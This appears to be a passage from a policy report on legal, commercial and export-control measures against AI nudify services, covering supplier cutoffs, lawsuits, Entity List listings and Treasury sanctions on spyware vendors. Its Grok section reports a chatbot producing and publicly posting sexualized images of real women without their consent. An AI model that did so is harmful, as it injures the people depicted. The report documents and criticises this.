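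No developer of an open-weight model appears to have sued anyone for using the model to make abusive images. Withdrawing a model achieves little. Runway, which published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but Hawkins and colleagues found that copies uploaded by other people still had more than 3 million downloads a month there.

### Claims over the photographs and the logos

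Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the person who took it. Someone who took a selfie can therefore object on copyright grounds when a nudify site copies and alters it, but someone photographed by a friend or an employer usually cannot. Very few people register their personal photographs, but the owner of an American photograph must do so before suing, and can usually claim fixed damages only if they registered it before the infringement began.

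Trademark law may be more useful here than it was to Microsoft. Many nudify sites display the logos of Visa, Mastercard or PayPal to reassure customers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that some "pay by card" buttons lead to a cryptocurrency service. A site that displays a payment company's logo without accepting its payments misleads customers about a business connection. The payment company could sue to have the logo removed, though the site could keep operating without it.

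The people depicted in fake intimate images have the strongest moral claim but have had few legal remedies. The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not let victims sue. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) reviewed 63 state laws in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* and found that several punish the "creation" of fake intimate images without defining the creator, who could be the person who uploads the photograph, the website or the developer of the model.

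A victim with a clear right to sue still has to find the operator. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind ClothOff, one of the best-known nudify services, after a classmate allegedly used it on her photograph. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believed the people running it were in Belarus.

### The size of the trade

Four counts give a rough idea of how many people use nudify services. Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, examined 34 providers in 2023. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* covered 31 sites, and Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* tracked ten of the largest. The institute's 2026 study was the broadest of the four.

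| Source | Period | Services counted | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | One month in 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million visits |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors |

The table cannot show a growth rate because the lists of sites differ, and it probably counts a person three times if they visited three sites. Indicator compared the same ten sites and found that their traffic had risen 4 percent in six months. The trade was therefore still growing, though slowly, after Meta's suit and a year of bad publicity.

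*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski et al., 2025) examined 20 nudification sites in July 2024, going through each as a new customer would but without uploading photographs or buying anything. Nineteen of the sites specialized in undressing women. On the cheapest paid plans, a picture cost 31 cents on average, and the lowest price was 6 cents. Only half the sites mentioned that the person in the photograph should consent, and none tried to check.

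The usual estimate of nudifiers' revenue, up to about $36 million a year, comes from Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied had affiliate schemes, most of which offered promoters 25 to 50 percent of the revenue from new customers. One service claims to have generated $2.6 million for its affiliates, but Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* notes that nobody could verify this.

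### What suppliers can cut off

Nudify sites depend on the same suppliers as ordinary online businesses. In a sample of 85 sites, Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62, and visitors could log in to 53 with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 sites it studied used Cloudflare and that the registrar Namecheap had registered 65 of the domains. The institute saw no sign that these companies knew what they were supporting.

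There are also fewer operators than sites. The institute examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an owner, based on matching website icons. A supplier that checks for such links could close a whole group of sites at once.

Losing a single supplier can shut down a site. MrDeepFakes, the largest site for sharing fake pornography of celebrities, closed in May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. The site's operators said they had lost data and would not relaunch it.

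The same month, Civitai's card processor stopped handling its payments because of the sexual content on the site. Civitai then banned models that depict real people, which its written policies had not required. It told users that the payment companies it was negotiating with had insisted on the ban. No court was involved, and the ban covered the tens of thousands of models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted.

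By July 2025, however, users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content that depicts people without their explicit consent, but Hawkins and colleagues had found nearly 200 such models there even before the ban, so the company was evidently not checking uploads systematically.

Some of the trade may have moved to freelancers. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a study of the freelance site Fiverr, found 593 listings for sexual content made with AI. Some sellers offered to fine-tune explicit models to order. About three-quarters of all the sellers had joined in 2025. The timing is consistent with a move away from Civitai, but the study does not trace where the sellers came from.

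Apple and Google appear to have acted against nudify apps in 2026. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found these apps in both companies' stores in March, but the same searches no longer brought them up in June. App stores are better placed than model repositories to restrict access, because most people cannot easily install apps from anywhere else, especially on an iPhone.

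Payment companies have less power over these sites than they once did. In 2024, 17 of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Several newer sites take Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app stores and spend inside Telegram. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found a popular site that recruits "dealers" through a public form. The dealers receive customers' money in personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App and pass it on, and the site promises them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

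Other operators sell access to their models through an API, the same kind of connection that Azure's customers use. Five of the sites Gibson and colleagues studied did this, for $20 to $299 a month. A buyer can open a new nudify site without training or running a model, and closing that site leaves the underlying model available. Cutting off the site that runs the model is therefore more effective than cutting off any one of its resellers.

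Coordination between suppliers would help, because a blocked operator can move to another host or registrar in a few hours, and a supplier that acts alone mostly loses a customer to a competitor. Meta began sharing the web addresses of nudify apps in March 2025 through Lantern, an industry programme for exchanging information about child abuse, and had passed on more than 3,800 by June. Ding and colleagues note that the National Association of Attorneys General has also written to payment companies and search engines about nudify apps.

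### San Francisco's suit and bans on the tools

Governments can sue without showing that an operator accessed a computer without permission or broke a contract. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites that had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. He used California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers seek penalties and court orders against businesses that operate unlawfully. He alleged that the operators had violated laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child abuse images.

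By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. One operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running such sites. No private suit against a nudify company has publicly achieved as much, but the result is limited because a site that blocks Californians can still serve users elsewhere.

A California law in force since January 2026 makes it easier to act against companies that supply nudify sites. A company that keeps providing a service to such a site for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does can be liable for helping it. Hosts and payment companies now have their own reason to cut off these sites, and victims have a defendant they can locate.

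In late 2025, a British company withdrew three nudify sites from Australia after the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, issued a formal warning. After discussions with eSafety, Hugging Face also changed its terms to require people who upload models to reduce the risk that others will use them to make child abuse material.

Some governments want to ban the tools themselves. In January 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government would use its Crime and Policing Bill to stop companies from supplying tools designed to make intimate images without consent. The bill has since become law. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add AI systems of this kind to the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits.

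The scope of a ban depends largely on how the word "designed" is interpreted. It clearly covers a site that advertises undressing, but it is hard to apply to an ordinary image editor. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found guides that recommended face-swap programs, video generators and clothes-changing tools made for the fashion industry as ways to undress people. A broad ban would cover many legitimate products, but a narrow one would encourage nudify sites to describe themselves as photo editors. A ban could also be hard to enforce. Britain already required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, yet only two of the 163 nudify sites accessible there in April 2026 did so.

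### Grok

The largest dispute over AI-generated sexual images in 2026 concerned a mainstream chatbot, Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI makes and which is built into his social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs on X, asking Grok to undress the women or put them in a transparent bikini. Grok posted the results publicly, where the women and their followers could see them.

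The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts from November 2025 to 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change women's clothes or appearance. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying users, and on 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people. Grok appears to have stopped complying after that, although people posted another 33,000 requests in February. Some of the images from December were still on X in late March.

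Other companies' models have weaknesses too. Ding and colleagues cite a *WIRED* investigation that found people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to alter pictures of women to show them in bikinis. Grok also published each picture to an audience, and the company took about two weeks to restrict it.

A platform suit was never likely because xAI owned X, so the company with the best evidence and the clearest contractual rights was also the company responsible. The suppliers also did little. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both apps stayed.

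WhatsApp had used its terms of service to win a judgment against NSO, whereas xAI used X's terms to dispute where one of the victims could sue. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York that month over sexualized images that Grok had made of her. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that X's terms required her to bring any case there.

Public authorities moved faster. Within weeks, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that supports victims of online abuse, had brought the case. The same order would have little effect on an anonymous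 site paid in cryptocurrency, but xAI has staff, revenue and users to lose in Europe.

People can still find nudify sites through X when Grok refuses their requests. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 5,745 direct links to commercial nudify sites in posts on the platform. One site ran at least five coordinated accounts to promote itself.

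## How the US Entity List works and whom it has reached

The US government can put a foreign company on the Entity List by a majority vote of a committee, even if the company has broken no American law, whereas a company that sues needs a legal claim against the defendant. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published such listings for spyware makers and Chinese AI developers. No maker of nudify apps or similar tools appears to be on the list.

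### From proposal to publication

An interagency body chaired by Commerce, the End-User Review Committee, decides who goes on the list. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure:

1. A member agency sends the chair a proposal to add a name.
2. The chair circulates it, and the members vote within 30 days unless they all agree to wait.
3. A majority is enough to add a name. Removing one takes a unanimous vote.
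4. An agency that loses the vote can take the matter to two higher interagency bodies in turn, and finally to the President.
5. BIS drafts the listing and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The target takes no part in the listing process. Federal agencies normally have to announce a new rule and invite comments before it takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from this requirement, as BIS notes in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Once listed, a company can write to the committee to ask for removal.

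The procedure has a deadline for the vote but none for publication, so an administration can leave an approved listing in a drawer.

### A low threshold

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements* requires the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a foreign party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American courts use almost the same words for the evidence a police officer needs to stop someone briefly in the street, which is less than an arrest requires. This standard is far lower than the clear and convincing evidence that Judge Hamilton required from WhatsApp. The published notice usually describes the conduct in a sentence or two and leaves out the evidence.

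The regulation gives examples of conduct that qualifies, such as supporting terrorists, supplying certain weapons and obstructing American inspections, but other conduct can qualify too. It counts protecting human rights worldwide as a foreign policy interest. The conduct need not involve American goods, as BIS settled when it created the broad test in Federal Register (2008). BIS can list a company for something outside the company's control, such as its government's refusal to let US inspectors in.

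BIS cannot add a "U.S. person" to the Entity List. The term includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States, so BIS cannot use the list against an American who fine-tunes a model for abuse.

A foreign maker of nudify apps could probably meet the test as written, because the committee could treat the mass production of fake nude images as a human rights abuse. That would be a new use of the list, since the human rights listings described below all concern companies that supplied governments.

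### What a listing forbids and what it leaves alone

A listing requires suppliers to get a licence for items subject to the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover goods, software and technology in the United States, American-made items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products with American content. For NSO and most of the other companies discussed here, the requirement covers all such items, including ordinary laptops. It applies whether the listed party is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the final user.

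The supplier has to apply for the licence. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. The supplier also carries most of the legal risk. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Goods already on their way when a listing takes effect may usually still be delivered.

Some listings also cover foreign products made with American technology. In October 2023 BIS applied that restriction to 13 Chinese companies over their work on advanced chips, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2023). Since the factories that make the most advanced chips depend on American tools, this can cut a chip designer off from a manufacturer in Taiwan. The restriction does much less harm to a spyware company that writes software and buys its phones and servers ready-made.

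A listing does not stop Americans from investing in a company, as the American investment in Candiru showed, or from lending to it or buying its products. It also leaves most services unrestricted, so an American lawyer, consultant or advertising agency may keep working for a listed company as long as the work involves no controlled software or technology. Separate rules restrict Americans' help with foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) proposed widening those rules, using a 2022 law that covers Americans' work for foreign military, security or intelligence services. Such a proposal might one day affect a spyware vendor's American staff, but would hardly affect a private app maker.

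### Two kinds of listing

BIS has listed some technology companies because it objected to what their products did to people, and others to keep American technology, above all advanced chips, away from China's military and its suppliers.

| Date | Listed | Stated ground | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek and four other Chinese companies | Part in repression and high-tech surveillance in Xinjiang | Abuse of people |
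| November 2021 | NSO and Candiru | Supplying spyware that governments used against journalists, activists and officials | Abuse of people |
| July 2023 | Four Intellexa and Cytrox companies | Trafficking in cyber exploits | Abuse of people |
| October 2023 | 13 Chinese chip companies | Work on advanced computing chips | Military or chips |
| February 2024 | Sandvine | Supplying technology for web monitoring and censorship in Egypt | Abuse of people |
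| January 2025 | Zhipu | Aiding China's military modernization with AI research | Military or chips |
| November 2026 | Megaspeed companies and Apex, an Alibaba unit | Risk of diverting advanced chips | Military or chips |

The kind of listing can help predict whom the government might list next. A developer whose model harms private individuals resembles the companies in the first group, but most AI developers listed since 2019 are in the second.

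### The surveillance listings

When it listed NSO and Candiru, the Bureau of Industry and Security said their tools had also helped governments silence dissidents living abroad, a practice known as transnational repression. The same day, it listed Positive Technologies of Russia and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy of Singapore for trafficking in hacking tools, and it did not have to identify any victims for either company.

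BIS used the same ground in July 2023 against Intellexa and Cytrox, the group behind the Predator spyware. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2023) names companies in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, all US allies or partners. Commerce said it was targeting their access to goods, software and technology that could help them develop surveillance tools, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*. A listing can restrict that access, but it did not bar customers from buying Predator.

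Sandvine, a Canadian company, sold network equipment rather than spyware. Its deep packet inspection products examine internet traffic as it crosses a network and can block or redirect it. Egypt used them to block news sites and to target political figures and human rights activists, according to the listing in Federal Register (2024). Citizen Lab had concluded in 2023 that someone used Sandvine equipment in Egypt to redirect the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an opposition politician, to a site that tried to install Predator spyware. BIS listed Sandvine's operations in six countries, including Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Access Now, which had campaigned against the company with the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, welcomed the decision in *More accountability*. BIS removed Sandvine from the list eight months later, after the company changed its business.

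The Sandvine case is a useful precedent for AI because BIS acted over what one customer did with the company's general-purpose product, which had many lawful uses.

### AI developers on the list

BIS listed AI companies before it listed any of these vendors. On 7 October 2019 it announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organizations to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police institutions. The other eight were companies, including SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, then China's best-known makers of facial recognition software, and iFlytek, which specialized in voice recognition. BIS treated these companies much as it later treated NSO, as suppliers whose products made a government's abuses easier.

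In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of language models, to the list along with several subsidiaries. BIS accused it of helping to modernize China's military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not seriously harm it. In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory known for publishing open models, on similar grounds.

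Neither listing had anything to do with what members of the public could make those models produce.

### What it cost them

Most of the listed AI companies kept growing, though some had trouble raising money. iFlytek's revenue rose from about 10.1 billion yuan in 2019 to 23.3 billion in 2024, although its net profit fell from about 820 million yuan to 560 million. SenseTime's revenue rose from 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to a peak of 4.7 billion in 2021, fell to 3.4 billion in 2023 and rose to 3.8 billion in 2024. The pandemic and Chinese cities' cuts in surveillance spending probably contributed more to the drop than the listing, which was by then several years old.

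Megvii applied to sell shares in Hong Kong six weeks before it was added to the Entity List. That application lapsed in early 2020, and the company withdrew a later one in Shanghai in 2024. In 2021, Yitu gave up its plans to sell shares in Shanghai. Both companies were losing a lot of money, and Chinese regulators also had questions, so the Entity List was at most part of the reason the share sales failed.

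SenseTime raised about $740 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in December 2021. It postponed the sale for about two weeks because the Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company. SenseTime had already been on the Entity List for two years, but that did not stop the sale because the list does not restrict investment.

Zhipu grew quickly from a small base after it was added to the Entity List. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was 191 million yuan, more than four times its revenue in the same period of 2024. In January 2026, it raised about $560 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

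The restrictions did less harm to these companies because their customers were mostly Chinese, Huawei offered them a domestic substitute for Nvidia's chips, and they found ways to keep using Nvidia's. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2023 that iFlytek was renting access to advanced Nvidia chips and that SenseTime was buying restricted components through intermediaries.

The listings damaged foreign partnerships. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a research collaboration with iFlytek in early 2020, though the listing did not require it to end all its dealings with the company.

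These figures may understate how much a listing would hurt a nudify business, which has no large home government to buy its products and no company like Huawei making chips for it. But such a business also needs far less equipment, so the effect could be smaller.

### The DeepSeek decision

DeepSeek's case stopped after step three of the procedure, the vote. The committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, as Stan reported in June 2026, but the administration did not publish the listings. At that point the administration had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026). One of Reuters' sources said some of the companies left off the list had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland.

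A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. The reported case against the company is based on this allegation and does not include Cisco researchers' finding that users could easily get harmful answers from its R1 model.

Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but separate controls already keep the most advanced ones from Chinese companies. Americans could still download and run the models DeepSeek has published, so a listing would do almost nothing to stop misuse of those models.

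The delay shows a weakness of the Entity List. An agreed listing can be held up for years if the President wants a trade deal, while an injunction binds NSO regardless of US relations with Israel. The risk of delay is highest for companies in countries that can retaliate, such as China.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Apex

In November 2026 BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Most belong to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. DeepSeek was not among them.

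Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents and Singapore police inspected a site together. Commerce added Megaspeed to the list 17 months later, by which time the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. No charges had been reported.

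BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting, or would divert, advanced chips to unauthorized users. It did not assert that any diversion had taken place. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous," saying Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government was still examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws.

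Alibaba may be right about Apex, but that would not matter much under the legal test, which required the committee only to find a risk. This lets the government use the Entity List quickly against a suspected smuggler, but an innocent company can also be listed with no chance to respond beforehand.

### Published models

US export control regulations do not cover published software or technology, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a 3D printer make a gun. Software or technology counts as published once its owner makes it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on a website that anyone can visit. A licence requirement for "all items subject to" the regulations therefore does not apply to published material, even when the person downloading it is on the Entity List.

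This exclusion has three consequences for open-weight models:

- **Publishing:** A developer can post a model's weights for the whole world without a licence, whatever the model was fine-tuned to do.
- **Downloading:** A listed company can take an American open-weight model from a public site, along with the free software needed to run and fine-tune it.
- **Sharing by a listed company:** The list restricts what people send to a listed company and leaves alone what the company gives out. Zhipu put its GLM-4.5 model on the American site Hugging Face in July 2025, six months after its listing, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it.

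A model might not count as published if users can get it only after the owner approves a request, or if its terms forbid them to pass on copies. An American who sent a private model file directly to a listed company would need a licence.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification for the weights of the most powerful closed models but left out models with published weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 BIS withdrew it, including the classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even if enforced, the rule would not have covered the image models that nudify sites use, which are far smaller and mostly open.

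### What a small developer would lose

If BIS listed a foreigner who fine-tunes image models for abuse and runs a small website, that person would lose access to some supplies but could do without most of them.

A shop that knew a person was on the Entity List could not legally sell them an American graphics card without a licence. But a powerful home computer is enough to fine-tune an image model. A listed person who already owns one can keep it, and a second-hand dealer is unlikely to check a customer's name against the list.

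The person could no longer legally get updates for American commercial software. But the usual tools for running and altering image models are free and public, so they count as published.

BIS has long held that renting out computing power is a service and does not export the chips to the customer who uses them remotely. New rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly close that gap. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers after delivery also needs a licence, and centres that already served them have 90 days to get one.

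These rules were written to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models abroad, and they apply whether or not the customer is on the Entity List. The maker of CrushAI would count as Chinese, because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China. But the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold works out as follows:

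- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Fine-tuning an image model takes one chip, and a small nudify site can probably run on a few. A developer on the Entity List could therefore keep renting computing power lawfully in most cases, if a cloud company would accept them as a customer.

Many cloud companies would be unwilling to serve a listed customer. Banks, payment processors and hosting companies check their customers against US government lists, and some refuse listed ones even where the law allows the business. For a site that depends on Cloudflare, Amazon or a card processor, losing those suppliers would probably hurt more than the export restriction itself. But suppliers can only refuse a listed customer if they know who it is, and the owners of nudify sites often hide behind shell companies or other people's accounts. Suppliers could also drop these sites today without waiting for a listing.

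If the person has already downloaded and altered an open-weight model, the listing would not stop that copy, or any copies other people have made, from working.

### New companies and the ownership rule

A listed company can also try to buy through another company. Traditionally, the Entity List has covered only the parties it names, so a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying American goods. SenseTime told investors in 2021 that its listing applied only to one Beijing subsidiary.

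BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. As BIS (2025) explained when it suspended the rule, the same restrictions would automatically apply to any company in which listed parties together owned 50 percent or more. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a firm and another owned 25 percent, their combined 55 percent would bring the firm under the rule. The Treasury already applies a similar test to companies owned by people under financial sanctions.

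The United States suspended the rule after six weeks, from 10 November 2025, in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 as the two countries prolonged their trade truce. As of early December 2026, a subsidiary of a listed company is not restricted unless BIS names it. The rule will come back into force in January unless BIS suspends it again.

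In the meantime BIS has to name companies one at a time, as it did with four in the Intellexa group and seven in the Megaspeed case. To deal with evasion, it can also privately tell a supplier that a particular customer may be a front for a listed company and that sales to it need a licence. Or it can list an address without a company's name, so that the restrictions apply to everyone who uses it.

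Even if it were in force, the Affiliates Rule would do little about a small developer who changes names. If BIS listed only the company, its owner could register a new one, which would be unrestricted because no listed party owned it. BIS would have to list the owner as well, which it cannot do without identifying them. Even then, the owner could avoid the rule by having a friend hold the new company's shares.

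## Financial sanctions and visa bans

The Treasury's financial sanctions close some of the gaps in the Entity List. They stop Americans from investing in a sanctioned company, and they automatically cover any company that sanctioned people mostly own. They can also freeze the personal accounts of the people behind a business, which export restrictions do not do.

### How an SDN designation works

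Most US sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The President first declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He can then freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, using an executive order to define the targets. Barack Obama used this power against hacking in April 2015 with Executive Order 13694, which four later orders have amended.

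Joe Biden rewrote the criteria four days before leaving office, in the White House's *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). After consulting the Justice and State departments, the Treasury can list someone who has:

- taken part in cyber activity, run at least partly from abroad, that threatens US security, foreign policy or the economy and involves disrupting computers, ransomware, interfering with elections, or stealing money, trade secrets or personal identifiers for gain
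- helped foreign hackers try to break into the computers of Americans or people in allied countries, if this poses a significant threat
- given material or technological support, goods or services to such activity or to anyone already listed under the order
- led a listed organization, sat on its board or acted on its behalf

The criterion on support is the one that best fits toolmakers such as Yegeniy Silayev, the seller of cryptors.

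In June 2025, Donald Trump's order *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) limited cyber sanctions to foreign persons by changing the wording from "any person" to "any foreign person". The Congressional Research Service (2025) could not find a case of cyber sanctions against a domestic person, so the change mostly confirmed existing practice. However, it rules out such sanctions against the two Americans whom Microsoft linked to Storm-2139.

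OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, publishes the names of the people it sanctions. Any American who holds a listed person's property must freeze and report it. The owner keeps the title but cannot use the property. Without a licence, Americans may not pay the person, supply them or accept anything from them, and the ban covers services such as advertising and consulting.

The same freeze applies to any company in which listed people together own 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the freeze covers both. Like the Affiliates Rule, it does not cover a company whose shares a friend holds for a listed person, until OFAC lists the company or the friend.

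### Why foreign banks comply

The freeze applies to Americans and to transactions that pass through the United States, but foreign banks usually comply too. Dollar payments between foreign banks normally pass through an American bank. US law also forbids foreigners to cause Americans to violate sanctions, even unwittingly, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

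A foreign bank that serves a listed customer also risks being sanctioned itself and losing access to dollars, a much greater loss than one customer's account. Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, said in November 2020 that she kept piles of cash at home because she had no bank account. The Treasury had listed her three months earlier, and the Hong Kong government was paying her salary in cash.

### The Intellexa designations

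On 5 March 2024 OFAC listed two people and five companies from the group behind Predator. It was the first time the Treasury had sanctioned a spyware organization, according to Axios' *Treasury sanctions Intellexa spyware consortium in unprecedented move* (2024). Four of the companies were already on the Entity List. OFAC added five people and another company on 16 September.

The roles below come from the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) and, for September, from SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Intellexa Executives as Surveillance Spyware Crackdown Expands*.

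| Round | Target | Role, according to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| March | Tal Dilian | Founder and architect of the spyware tools |
| March | Sara Hamou | Specialist in offshore companies who managed parts of the group and rented its Greek offices |
| March | Intellexa S.A., Greece | Developed software and exported surveillance tools to authoritarian governments |
| March | Intellexa Limited, Ireland | Resold technology and held assets |
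| March | Cytrox AD, North Macedonia | Developed Predator |
| March | Cytrox Holdings, Hungary | Developed Predator before Cytrox AD took over |
| March | Thalestris Limited, Ireland | Held the distribution rights and acted as financial holding company |
| September | Felix Bitzios | Owned a company that supplied Predator to a foreign government |
| September | Andrea Gambazzi | Owned Thalestris and Intellexa Limited |
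| September | Merom Harpaz | Top executive and manager of Intellexa S.A. |
| September | Panagiota Karaoli | Director of several companies under Thalestris |
| September | Artemis Artemiou | General manager and board member of Cytrox Holdings |
| September | Aliada Group, British Virgin Islands | Enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions for the group |

Most of the people on this list ran companies or moved money. The Record's *US hits Intellexa spyware maker with more sanctions* reports that officials said they needed the second round because Intellexa had shifted funds and kept selling Predator through other holding companies since March. One official called these moves "shell games".

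Listing individuals makes sanctions harder to evade. Roberts, Herr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Markets Matter* that spyware vendors change their names while the same people move between them. Before Intellexa, Dilian had founded two other surveillance companies, Circles and WiSpear. Roberts and colleagues also counted at least five Intellexa companies that the United States had not listed by April 2024, several of which had changed their names.

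The 50 percent rule may have covered some of those five, but a bank would have had to work out who owned them, which could be hard. In March the Treasury described the group's companies as wholly or partly under Dilian's control, but in September it identified Gambazzi as the owner of two of them. A bank can more easily check the name of a director or shareholder on an account application.

The official also told reporters that Intellexa was struggling to move money and that some skilled engineers were avoiding the industry for fear of sanctions. The official gave no figures, but the claim about engineers is plausible, since a sanctioned engineer could lose a bank account and a career. The threat has weakened since the Treasury removed Hamou, Gambazzi and Harpaz from the sanctions list in December 2025.

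Europe did not follow with its own sanctions, although several of the companies were in EU countries. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch politician who had worked on the European Parliament's spyware inquiry, accused European governments of giving Intellexa tax breaks, contracts and export licences, according to ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions*.

### Theft of data or abuse of human rights

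OFAC sanctioned all six September targets on the same legal ground. It found them responsible for, or complicit in, cyber activity that seriously threatened the United States and misappropriated things such as personal identifiers for financial gain. The Treasury thus treated selling spyware as a form of data theft, even for people whose work was setting up companies.

Fidler (2024), in *Sanctions for Spyware*, argues for using human rights sanctions instead. The Global Magnitsky programme, which takes its name from a Russian whistleblower who died in custody, lets the government freeze the assets of people responsible for serious human rights abuse and of those who materially support them. Fidler, a law professor, sets out how it could apply to the spying on Ahmed Eltantawy, the politician in the Sandvine case:

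1. Egypt arrested his friends and relatives on terrorism charges that human rights groups called political. Earlier Magnitsky cases suggest that this would count as abuse.
2. The United States would list the Egyptian agency responsible.
3. Citizen Lab's forensic work links the Egyptian government to the use of Predator against him.
4. The United States would list the vendor for giving the agency technological support.

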